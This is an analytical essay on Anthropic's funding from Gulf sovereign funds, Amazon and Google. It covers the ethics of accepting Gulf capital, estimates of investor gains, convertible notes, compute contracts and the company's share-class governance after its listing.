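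Anthropic has also criticised governments other than China's. In January Amodei ranked democracies second among the threats, because they might use AI against their own people. He wrote that democracies should treat using AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda as a "bright red line". When he told staff in the memo that Anthropic would not build data centres in the Gulf, he applied his worry about authoritarian governments to the UAE and Qatar, at some cost to the company.

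The customer rule seems to be based on whether a country is an adversary of the United States. According to The Decoder, it also covers companies under majority control from Russia, Iran and North Korea, which the United States classes as adversaries. None of the three has a lab near the frontier, so Anthropic's reason for concentrating on China cannot explain their inclusion. Repression alone cannot explain it either, because the UAE would then be a candidate. In its announcement, Anthropic referred to "adversarial nations" and to the strategic interests of the United States and its allies.

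Anthropic seems to mean what it says about China. It was the first American AI company to limit sales to Chinese firms in this way, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), and an executive put the effect on revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". The rule also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Claude, so Anthropic gets some benefit in return for the lost sales.

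So Anthropic's concerns extend beyond China. It will not sell to companies that America's adversaries control. It is wary of building data centres under other authoritarian governments, but it will take their money. That is a defensible policy for an American company. But Anthropic describes it in terms of a broader contest between democracies and authoritarian regimes, which makes it unclear which side Abu Dhabi is on.

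The June essay makes that question harder to avoid. Amodei proposed a coalition that would begin with democracies and later admit countries "less naturally aligned" with them if they met its standards. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. If The Intercept's account of the UAE is right, the UAE would have to change a good deal before it could join, although it became a shareholder in Anthropic without having to change anything.

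### Wanting a ban, then doing the thing anyway

Amodei answered the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that a company may push for a rule that binds everyone and, if that effort fails, do what its competitors do. Whether this defense is sound depends on what the rule was meant to prevent.

A woman who campaigns for a higher income tax to pay for hospitals is not a hypocrite if her side loses and she goes on paying only what she owes. Her extra payment would not build a hospital, but a tax on everyone would, and she is willing to pay it when other people do. She never claimed that each person has a duty to pay more regardless of what others do, and she wrongs no one by paying what the law requires.

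A prison guard might campaign for a law against beating prisoners, then join the other guards in beating them when the campaign fails. He can't excuse himself by saying that he had wanted a ban, or that somebody else would have beaten the prisoner anyway. He wanted the law because beating prisoners is wrong, and it is still wrong without the law. The guard's reason for restraint was the harm to the prisoner, so unlike the taxpayer's reason for paying more, it didn't depend on others doing the same.

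The Gulf stakes resemble the taxpayer's case if what matters is the total wealth and power that AI brings to repressive governments, and if a refusal by Anthropic would barely reduce that total. MGX's stakes in OpenAI and xAI make the second condition plausible. The Gulf stakes resemble the guard's case if selling shares to a repressive government is itself a way of taking part in its surveillance and imprisonment of people. On this view, it doesn't matter how many other labs have sold shares to MGX.

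A sale of shares alone is more like the taxpayer's case. It does not put anyone under surveillance, and Abu Dhabi can jail its critics with or without a stake in Anthropic. Selling Claude to an Emirati security agency that used it to find dissidents would be much closer to the guard's case, because Anthropic's own product would be used to do the harm. No one has shown that this has happened.

But the taxpayer example fits Anthropic less well, because the woman is one of millions of taxpayers and only a handful of companies can train frontier models. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI company in Silicon Valley, according to The National. MGX could have invested in another lab, but it could not have earned Anthropic's gains there. A refusal would therefore have cost Abu Dhabi something, at least while Anthropic was private and could choose who bought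 its shares.

Anthropic has lobbied for chip controls, but these do not cover share sales. In June Amodei made proposals on testing, taxes, civil liberties and the supply chain, and backed two bills in Congress that would tighten the chip controls. He did not propose limiting how much of a frontier lab a foreign government may own. If he believes that labs sell shares to such governments only because no rule stops every lab from doing so, he could call for that rule and promise that Anthropic would follow it.

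## Whether Anthropic needed Gulf money

Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would find it "substantially harder" to stay at the frontier without Gulf capital. Whether he was right depends on how much the Gulf funds supplied and how much Anthropic could have raised elsewhere. The funds have disclosed little about what they paid, but share prices and the funds' statements allow rough estimates. Even if Anthropic needed the money to stay at the frontier, that would justify taking it only if the company's purpose required being there, which some safety critics doubt.

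### What the Gulf funds bought

Abu Dhabi's first Anthropic shares came from FTX's bankruptcy estate, so the money went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell most of its stake to two dozen institutional investors for $884 million, according to CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024). The largest buyer, Mubadala's subsidiary ATIC Third International Investment Company, agreed to take 16,664,167 shares. DAMAC, a private developer in Dubai, paid the estate $50 million for about 1.67 million shares, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. That is about $30 a share, and at the same price ATIC would have paid about $500 million.

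Qatar's QIA bought new shares from Anthropic in September 2025. Maceda reported for Zawya that QIA did not disclose the amount. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported that Anthropic called QIA a "significant" investor. In May 2026 QIA (2026) announced that it was investing for the third consecutive round, so it must also have bought in February. MGX was one of five co-leads in the February round, behind the two main leads, and bought again in May. Varghese (2026) reported in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX then added to its stake at the listing.

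| Date | Gulf buyer | Transaction | Amount the buyer paid | Anthropic's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | ATIC (Mubadala, Abu Dhabi) | Resale of FTX's shares | About $500 million (estimate) | About $18 billion |
| September 2025 | QIA | Series F, $13 billion | Unknown | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | MGX | Series G, $30 billion | "Hundreds of millions" under discussion | $380 billion |
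| February 2026 | QIA | Series G, $30 billion | Unknown | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | MGX and QIA | Series H, $65 billion | Unknown | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | MGX | Stock market listing | Unknown | $1.5 trillion |

### What the funds gained at the listing

MGX's spokesperson said it had a paper gain of about $20 billion at the end of the first day of trading, when Anthropic's shares stood at $97.17. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, described MGX as one of the company's largest institutional investors, excluding strategic shareholders and founders. Lichtenberg (2026) calculated in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Amazon and Google together gained far more, about $260 billion even at the lower offering price. Anthropic's share price fell 9% the next day, which would have cut MGX's gain by at least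 $1.8 billion.

MGX's figure probably includes the shares that Mubadala's subsidiary bought from FTX. Mubadala helped found MGX, which already held a stake in Anthropic before the February 2026 round. UAE Perspectives' *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026) described MGX's purchase as building on Mubadala's 2024 investment.

The size of the gain supports the same conclusion. In September 2026 Anthropic split each of its shares into ten, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). ATIC's purchase therefore became about 167 million shares, worth about $16.2 billion at the first day's closing price. Subtracting the $500 million that ATIC probably paid leaves a gain of about $15.7 billion.

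MGX could hardly have made $20 billion on its later purchases alone. Investors in the May round paid $589.01 a share, according to the *Anthropic stock* page of Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares. That is $58.90 after the split, so they had gained 65% by the end of the first day of trading. A billion dollars invested in February would have gained at most about $2.9 billion. To make the rest of the $20 billion without the FTX shares or another early stake, MGX would have had to invest about $26 billion in May. That is 40% of the round and more than half of the $49 billion that MGX raised for its first fund, which has also invested in other companies.

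If the figure does include the FTX shares, only about $4.3 billion of the gain came from later purchases. MGX could have made that by investing roughly $3 billion to $7 billion across the February and May rounds. The lower amount assumes that it put close to $1 billion into the February round, and the higher amount assumes that it invested nearly all of the money in May.

Nearly four-fifths of MGX's gain would then come from shares that Abu Dhabi bought 16 months before the memo, in a sale that brought Anthropic no cash. Critics who attribute the $20 billion to Amodei's decision to seek Gulf money would overstate its effect several times over, at least for Abu Dhabi. Anthropic still bears some responsibility for the gain on those earlier shares, because its executives ruled out Saudi buyers in 2024 and apparently did not object to Mubadala.

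Abu Dhabi's government may not receive all the profit either. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported that the emirate had turned to outside investors for MGX's fund. If that fund holds some of the Anthropic shares, those investors will receive part of the gain.

Qatar's rate of return can be estimated, but not the total. A dollar that QIA invested in May 2026 was worth about $1.65 at the end of the first day's trading. A dollar invested in September 2025 could have grown to as much as $7.50, judging by how far Anthropic's valuation rose after allowing for the new money in each round. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because Anthropic also issued shares outside those rounds.

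### How much of Anthropic's capital came from the Gulf

According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. Gulf funds joined three of its private rounds, which raised $108 billion in total. The funds supplied only part of that money, but Anthropic could have returned the full $108 billion in October and still had $23 billion left.

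The press reported a rough size only for the February purchase. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), citing anonymous sources, reported that MGX was in talks to provide "hundreds of millions of dollars". An investment under $1 billion would be at most about 3% of the $30 billion round and less than 1% of all the capital Anthropic had raised by October. By June, Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute, according to Semafor, so MGX's contribution would have paid for less than a month of it.

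MGX's total was probably larger. If the estimate of $3 billion to $7 billion is right, MGX supplied between 2% and 5% of the money Anthropic had raised by October. QIA's purchases would add to that. Gulf money has been more important to at least one competitor. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reported that Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into a $20 billion round at xAI, which is 15% of the round.

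Anthropic could probably have replaced the Gulf money, because its rounds kept growing beyond the sums first reported. When QIA was in talks to join the Series F round, the press expected Anthropic to raise up to $5 billion, but it raised $13 billion. ICONIQ, Fidelity and Lightspeed led the round, according to QIA (2025). Unless QIA put in more than $8 billion, which would be unusual for a fund that was not a lead investor, Anthropic would have passed $5 billion without it.

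The February round also ended up larger than expected. Bloomberg's sources expected more than $20 billion, and two days later Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) put the final sum at $30 billion. The difference of up to $10 billion could be ten times the most that MGX was then discussing investing. Some investors may have joined because well-known funds were already in, but MGX was one of many such funds.

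Capital was abundant by the time Anthropic went public. The company priced its IPO above the range investors had expected, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Buyers paid about $93.5 billion for the 1.127 billion shares reported in Anthropic's closing announcement, and 界面 put the concurrent private sale at another $26 billion.

On this evidence, Anthropic did not need Gulf money to stay at the frontier. Its defenders have some good replies, but most of them show only that the money was useful.

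### What Anthropic could have known in 2025

Amodei wrote the memo before any of this had happened. In July 2025, investors had most recently valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and Epoch AI later estimated that the company spent more than twice its revenue that year. It would be unfair to expect him to have foreseen a valuation of $965 billion ten months later. A company that waits until it is short of cash to look for new investors will get poor terms, if it finds any. Even in 2026, one investor told Semafor that Anthropic was in "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt.

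This is a fair defence of the memo and of letting QIA into the September 2025 round, but a weaker defence of selling shares to Gulf funds in two later rounds. By the first, in February 2026, Anthropic had already sold $13 billion of shares at about three times its March 2025 valuation, and could see that other investors wanted more. By the second, in May, it was raising $65 billion. Both times, it had much better evidence than before that it could manage without Gulf money.

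Amodei estimated that $100 billion or more in Gulf capital was available, which was more than the whole company was worth at the time. If Gulf investors had put in $100 billion at the March 2025 valuation, they would have owned about 62% of Anthropic, too large a stake to call "narrowly scoped". In July 2025, Anthropic could therefore have taken only a small part of the available money without selling most of itself, and a small part is easier to replace.

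Another defence is that Gulf funds helped even if they bought little, because an extra bidder can push up the price. Anthropic sold about 7.1% of itself in the Series F round. If investors had valued the company 5% lower before the new money, it would have had to sell nearly 7.5% to raise the same $13 billion. Existing shareholders, including employees and founders, would have given up about another third of a percentage point of the company, worth about $6 billion at the first day's closing price, so they had good reason to want another bidder. But Anthropic would have had the same $13 billion for research either way, and it is not known whether Gulf bids moved the price.

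Anthropic's future bills are a better reason to think it needed Gulf money. Mowshowitz put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more. The $131 billion on hand would cover about a sixth of that. Anthropic can pay for part of the rest from sales, which came to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it would be in trouble if its growth stalled while the bills kept coming. A few billion dollars from MGX makes little difference to such large commitments, but a fund willing to invest tens of billions during a bad year might help a lot.

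So the Gulf funds may matter more to Anthropic as a backup source of money for future rounds than for what they have invested so far. But the more Anthropic counts on them, the more they will have of the "soft power" that worried Amodei.

If Anthropic had turned MGX away, the fund might have put the money into a competitor, but this would have made little difference. MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, and another $7 billion would have added less than 6% to it.

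### Whether safety work needs a frontier company

Anthropic's legal purpose does not require it to be at the frontier. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states the aim of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, which a lab a year behind the leaders could still do. The case for being at the frontier depends on the argument in the company's 2023 essay that much safety research needs the most capable models.

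If that is true, somebody must study the most capable models, but they need not work for a company that builds and sells them. Outside researchers can test a competitor's model, and Anthropic accepts a version of this. According to Mowshowitz, it is willing to have outside testers, called embedded evaluators, work inside a lab.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that testing a finished model is only part of safety research. To learn whether a different training method would make a model more honest, researchers have to train models both ways and compare them. That takes a great deal of compute and access to the model's internals. A lab can refuse to give outsiders either one, or withdraw them when the findings are embarrassing. A company with its own frontier models doesn't have to ask permission. This is a good reason for some safety researchers to work at a frontier lab, but it doesn't settle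 whether safety-minded people should have founded another one.

Anthropic sells its large models, rather than training them only for research, partly for financial reasons. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's 2025 revenue exceeded the cost of the compute that served its customers by about $1.8 billion, which could go towards research and other costs. Without customers, Anthropic would have needed more money from investors, perhaps including Gulf ones. But depending on sales also gives the company a reason to release models quickly.

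The company also argues that building a leading model gives it influence. Governments and competitors may pay more attention to such a lab, and a safety-minded lab can show that caution is compatible with commercial success. But according to Mowshowitz's summary of the prospectus, Anthropic will not pace the frontier on its own, and it thinks the measures for doing so, apart from the embedded evaluators, are no good unless the whole industry adopts them. That is reasonable if slowing down alone would only give the lead to someone less careful. It also means that, until there is an agreement, Anthropic will keep advancing the frontier much as its competitors do.

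People who worry about a race between labs have an objection that applies to investors anywhere, not only in the Gulf. More capital buys more compute, which produces more capable models sooner, and competitors then hurry to match them. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic conceded some risk of this. If the world needs more time to learn how to control AI, then $141 billion for a frontier lab is harmful even if every investor is a democracy or a pension fund. On this view, a dollar from Singapore's GIC does the same damage as a dollar from MGX, and the character of the Emirati government is a separate problem.

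The objection has become stronger since 2023. Mowshowitz described Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He also said that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Many safety critics consider recursive self-improvement one of the most dangerous things a lab could attempt, because capabilities might advance faster than anyone can check them. Investors are therefore helping to pay for this work as well as for safety research.

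Some people welcome the acceleration. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, wrote approvingly that the Gulf's appetite for AI infrastructure gives the United States "an external accelerator". Someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast could make the same point as a criticism.

Anthropic's best answer is that the race would continue without it. OpenAI, Google and xAI all have large resources, so Anthropic is responsible only for the extra speed it adds, and it can weigh its safety research against that. This argument was more persuasive when Anthropic was a small lab trying to keep up. Now that it has become the most valuable company in its field, it is more likely to be setting the pace. Whether Anthropic should be at the frontier depends on how much faster its competitors move because of it and how much of its safety research nobody else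 would have done. Informed people still disagree widely about both.

The few billion dollars from the Gulf purchases probably did little to keep Anthropic at the frontier or to speed up the AI race. Critics who cite the company's huge cash reserves to show that it didn't need Gulf money cannot consistently blame the same money for a large acceleration. They have a stronger case when they object to the profits that went to Gulf rulers, or to the influence those rulers might acquire.

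## What Amazon, Google and other technology companies own and are owed

The Gulf funds supplied a few billion dollars of Anthropic's capital. By the time Anthropic went public, Amazon and Google had together invested about $51 billion and owned 28% of the company. Amodei required Gulf money to be "purely financial". Amazon and Google are more than financial investors, because they also supply Anthropic's compute, resell Claude and sell competing models.

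### From the first investments to the listing

Amazon and Google began investing in Anthropic in 2023. Amazon put in around $8 billion over several instalments, largely through convertible notes (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*), while Google bought shares. In late 2025 Nvidia committed $10 billion and Microsoft, also a major investor in OpenAI, committed $5 billion.

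Amazon and Google promised much larger sums in April 2026. Amazon paid $5 billion at once and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Google paid $10 billion at once and promised another $30 billion if Anthropic met certain milestones.

More of this money arrived within weeks. The May funding round included $15 billion that cloud companies had already committed, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Amazon bought $10 billion of Anthropic stock over the whole second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. So Amazon probably supplied $5 billion of the $15 billion, on top of its April payment, and Google the other $10 billion. That would leave $15 billion from Amazon and $20 billion from Google, the amounts Forlini listed as potential financing in October. It would also mean Google had invested only about $3 billion before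 April 2026, since Lichtenberg put its total before the listing at about $23 billion.

When Anthropic listed, seven companies bought $26 billion of its Class N stock, which generally carries no vote. *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), gives the amounts from the final prospectus. Google and Nvidia each spent $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion, and TSMC's investment arm $500 million. Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft spent $1 billion each. All seven paid $83 a share, the same price as the public.

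Some of this money had been promised earlier. Nvidia's purchase matches the amount it committed in 2025, and Cape Fear Advisors inferred that the two are the same money. AMD's purchase counts towards the up to $5 billion it agreed to invest when it signed a hardware supply deal in July. Google was using an option from an agreement earlier in 2026. Adding up all the announcements will therefore overstate what the technology companies have paid.

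### What the stakes were worth

Each company's stake is worth the number of shares it holds times the offering price. Its paper gain, or profit not yet turned into cash, is that value minus what it paid.

| At the listing | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 1.94 billion | 1.77 billion |
| Part of the company | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Paid in | $18 billion | $33 billion |
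| Paper gain | $143 billion | $114 billion |

The two gains add up to $257 billion, which Lichtenberg rounded to $260 billion. Each $1 increase in the share price adds $3.7 billion, so the combined gain was about $310 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17.

The percentages in the prospectus are slightly too high. Two days after pricing, Anthropic announced that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy another 147 million shares. That reduced Amazon's stake to about 14.5% and Google's to 13.3%.

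These percentages are based on the 13.2 billion shares that existed after the offering, worth $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation counts about 18.1 billion shares, including ones that the company may later issue to employees and to Amazon. Applying the percentages to that valuation would wrongly put Amazon's stake at about $220 billion.

Valuing Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock at the public price is reasonable. According to Anthropic, Class N stock generally becomes ordinary Class A stock, with one vote a share, when sold to an unrelated buyer. The buyer therefore has no reason to ask for a discount. But if Amazon or Google tried to sell a billion shares quickly, the price would fall.

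Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $60.6 billion at the end of 2025, based on figures in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), and at $238.7 billion nine months later, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026). Only $10 billion of the increase came from new investment. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's rising value added $16.8 billion to Amazon's pre-tax income, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years*.

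When such gains stop, later results look worse by comparison. Amazon's sales rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026, but its net income fell 2.4%. The company attributed the fall mainly to a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Amazon also spent $42.4 billion more cash than it took in over the previous 12 months, and paper gains provide no cash for data centres.

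### Amazon's convertible notes

Amazon's table entry leaves out most of its convertible notes. Just before the listing, it held notes with a principal of $6.2 billion. They convert into a fixed number of shares, about 1.84 billion, or $3.37 a share. At the $83 a share the public paid, those shares were worth $152.8 billion, about 25 times what Amazon had lent.

Because the number of shares is fixed, Amazon gets the whole benefit when the price rises. The notes that remain after the listing convert at $3.37 or at a recent average market price, whichever is lower, so Amazon would receive more shares if that average were below $3.37. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted by their due date.

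Amazon converted notes into about 293 million shares at the listing. Notes for the other 1.55 billion shares remained unconverted because the agreement lets Amazon convert only while its stake is no more than 12% of Anthropic. Amazon could have waived this limit but chose not to.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic despite a 12% ceiling, probably because the two percentages use different share counts. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares would be 12% of about 16.1 billion, which is between the 13.2 billion shares outstanding and the 18.1 billion in the widest count.

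If Amazon converted everything, it would own about 3.48 billion shares. Conversion creates new shares, so Anthropic's total would grow from 13.2 billion to nearly 14.8 billion. Amazon would then own 23.6% of the company, and the new shares would be worth about $128 billion at the offering price.

The $260 billion figure for the two companies' gains is therefore too low. It subtracts all the money Amazon paid in, including roughly $5 billion for notes it has not converted, but doesn't count the shares those notes can be converted into. With those shares included, the gain at $83 a share is about $385 billion.

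The ceiling is also weaker than it sounds, because it limits how much of Anthropic Amazon can hold at one time but not how much it can eventually earn. Notes can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the ceiling, which happens whenever Amazon sells shares or Anthropic issues enough new ones. Amazon could sell some stock, convert more notes and repeat the process.

Anthropic recorded a paper loss of $94.3 billion on the notes in the first nine months of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors compared the two companies' filings and found that Anthropic valued the notes at $130.5 billion on 30 September, while Amazon valued them at $146.2 billion. Before the listing, there was no market price to check either valuation against.

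### The compute Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes these sums "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus. Microsoft is due at least $47.2 billion by June 2033.

Amazon can expect about six dollars of sales to Anthropic for each dollar it has invested, and Google nearly four. Those sales are not all profit, because both companies must first build and power the data centres. A cloud company might still consider the investment worthwhile just to gain Anthropic as a customer.

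The money Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic would cover only 22% of the minimum Anthropic has promised to pay them under these contracts. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end each of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it. It can also end parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft fails to deliver. Neither provision applies if Anthropic has reserved more capacity than it needs.

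The contracts matter much more to Anthropic than to its suppliers. Spread evenly, they would cost Anthropic about $16.5 billion a year at Google and $11 billion at Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that these payments equal about 4% of annual revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 1.5% for Amazon. The combined $27.5 billion is about 40% of what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace.

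Amazon also supplies OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor. In its first-quarter 2026 results, Amazon announced that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and that OpenAI would use about two.

A supplier can win a large compute contract from Anthropic without owning its shares. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX, Forlini reported. SpaceX has an AI business that competes with Anthropic and is not among Anthropic's known investors.

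### Investor, supplier, reseller and rival

One company can have all these roles. Suppose a bank runs its software on Google's cloud and wants to add an AI model. It can buy Claude through Google's marketplace, an online catalogue of other companies' products, and pay through its Google account. Google keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, which spends some of it on Google's computers. If the sale makes Anthropic more valuable, Google also gains as a shareholder. If the bank instead chooses Gemini, Google's own model, Google shares none of the money with Anthropic.

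Google benefits whether a customer chooses Claude or Gemini. As a shareholder, it loses about 13 cents for every dollar of value Anthropic loses, while it owns all of the value Gemini gains. The fees and the compute contract narrow the gap, but Google probably still has a commercial reason to prefer Gemini. Amazon is in a similar position with its Nova models, although it gains less by winning customers from Claude as its stake in Anthropic grows.

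The marketplaces have become one of Anthropic's main sales channels, bringing in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. EconoTimes put total revenue for those months at $33.24 billion, so marketplace sales came to about $14.6 billion.

When a customer buys through a cloud company's marketplace, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's fee as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Those fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Marketplace sales account for less than 44% of what Anthropic has left after paying the fees.

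Anthropic told investors that the cloud companies, which also compete with it, can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms. As suppliers, they may learn how much compute Anthropic needs, and could give priority to their own models when chips are scarce. The prospectus calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

Anthropic has good reasons to accept this. Large businesses can buy Claude through their existing contracts with the cloud companies, and most of Anthropic's revenue still comes from outside the marketplaces. But if Anthropic wanted to leave one of these partners, it would have to replace a supplier and a sales channel at the same time, and the partner would keep its shares.

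### Google's milestones and Broadcom's notes

The further $30 billion that Google promised in April depends on revenue targets, while Amazon's further funding depends on compute capacity. Rijo reported that Anthropic blacked out the targets and capacity figures in the contracts it filed, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the conditions are.

This makes it hard to judge how strongly the targets push Anthropic to release models early. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so a target set in the spring might have been easy to reach by the autumn. The listing also weakened the incentive. Anthropic received about $117.6 billion, before fees, from the public offering and the private sale, so it could more easily do without the $20 billion that Google had yet to invest as of October.

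The arrangement for Amazon's remaining $15 billion expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the listing counts as one, Anthropic has until May 2029 to use the money.

Broadcom's financing is different because it gives Anthropic no cash. Broadcom helps make Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU computing capacity over five years for $125.2 billion. An Anthropic subsidiary will owe Broadcom rent each quarter. Instead of paying it all in cash, the subsidiary can give Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes could cover about a third of the total rent.

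The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds each quarter's interest to the debt instead of collecting it, then charges the next quarter's interest on the larger sum. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.9 billion at 13%.

The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Amazon lent cash that Anthropic could spend on anything, whereas Broadcom is only letting Anthropic delay paying a bill. Both arrangements could leave a supplier owning more of the company.

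Broadcom gets a very large customer. Anthropic expects to have chips before it has earned all the money to pay for them, but it might lose help with the rent when it most needs it. Certain defaults could make much of the lease due immediately and would also limit Anthropic's ability to pay with notes. KSL reported that Anthropic had already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and might have to add more.

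### Why the published totals differ

News reports have put Anthropic's compute commitments at from about $320 billion to $900 billion. The totals differ mainly because some reports count only leases, or only contracts that start soon, while others count nearly everything Anthropic has agreed to buy or rent.

Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, put future leases of compute and infrastructure at $417 billion. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, gave a lower total for leases that Anthropic had signed by the end of June but that had not yet begun.

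| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $321.4 billion | Leases signed by 30 June 2026 that had not started | Global Data Center Hub |
| $417 billion | Leases of compute and infrastructure, starting in 2026 or 2027 | Hoffman and colleagues, Forlini |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
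| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
| $671.5 billion | Signed compute contracts at full value, including optional maximums | AIStockWire |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute | EconoTimes |

These totals overlap, so adding them would count some amounts twice. Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion is also a broad total, covering all of Anthropic's compute commitments.

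Even the broadest total is not ordinary debt, because Anthropic will receive computing power in return for most of the money and can avoid some of the payments. An earlier version of the total was $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion was conditional or cancellable, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The remaining amount, about $680 billion, was neither conditional nor cancellable.

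Anthropic expects about half of the $900.9 billion in payments to fall due before the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic plans for growth near the bottom tenth of the range it thinks possible, so that it can still pay its suppliers if demand is lower than expected. The Google, Amazon, SpaceX and Broadcom commitments described here all began later, and Anthropic has not published the forecast it used when it signed them.

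## Whether investors without votes can influence the company

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic has promised to pay them at least $231 billion for compute. Neither company can vote for Anthropic's directors. Their lack of votes is a good reason not to fear a takeover, but a weaker reason not to fear that Anthropic will hesitate to displease a company or government it depends on.

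### Who controls Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic has five classes of stock. Classes A and N carry a claim on the company's profits, while the other three exist only to allocate power.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders, founders and others | One vote a share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one |
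| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The general vote covers most of what shareholders decide, including three of the seven board seats. Class F is a single share that Anthropic can't dilute by issuing more stock. A bidder could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose every general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out that the founders would keep control of the general vote even if they gave away nearly all their other shares. Each has pledged to give away 80%.

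Outside investors lost a board seat when the company listed. Before then, investors holding voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) described in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote now fills all three seats that the trust does not, so the founders decide who holds them.

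The founders' majority has limits. If most of them can't agree how to vote their share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Class A shareholders would then decide general matters, though the trust would still choose most directors.

Delaware law gives a class of shares a separate vote on a charter amendment that would harm that class's rights, even if the class has no other vote. Amazon and Google hold most of the Class N stock, so together they could block such an amendment. This protects their investment but gives them no say over which models Anthropic trains or releases.

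It is less clear which class of stock the Gulf funds hold. MGX was not among the seven companies that bought Class N stock at the listing, so any shares it bought then were almost certainly Class A. The shares that MGX and QIA bought earlier may also be Class A, because neither fund is a business partner in the way Amazon is, but Anthropic's description of the classes is not enough to confirm this.

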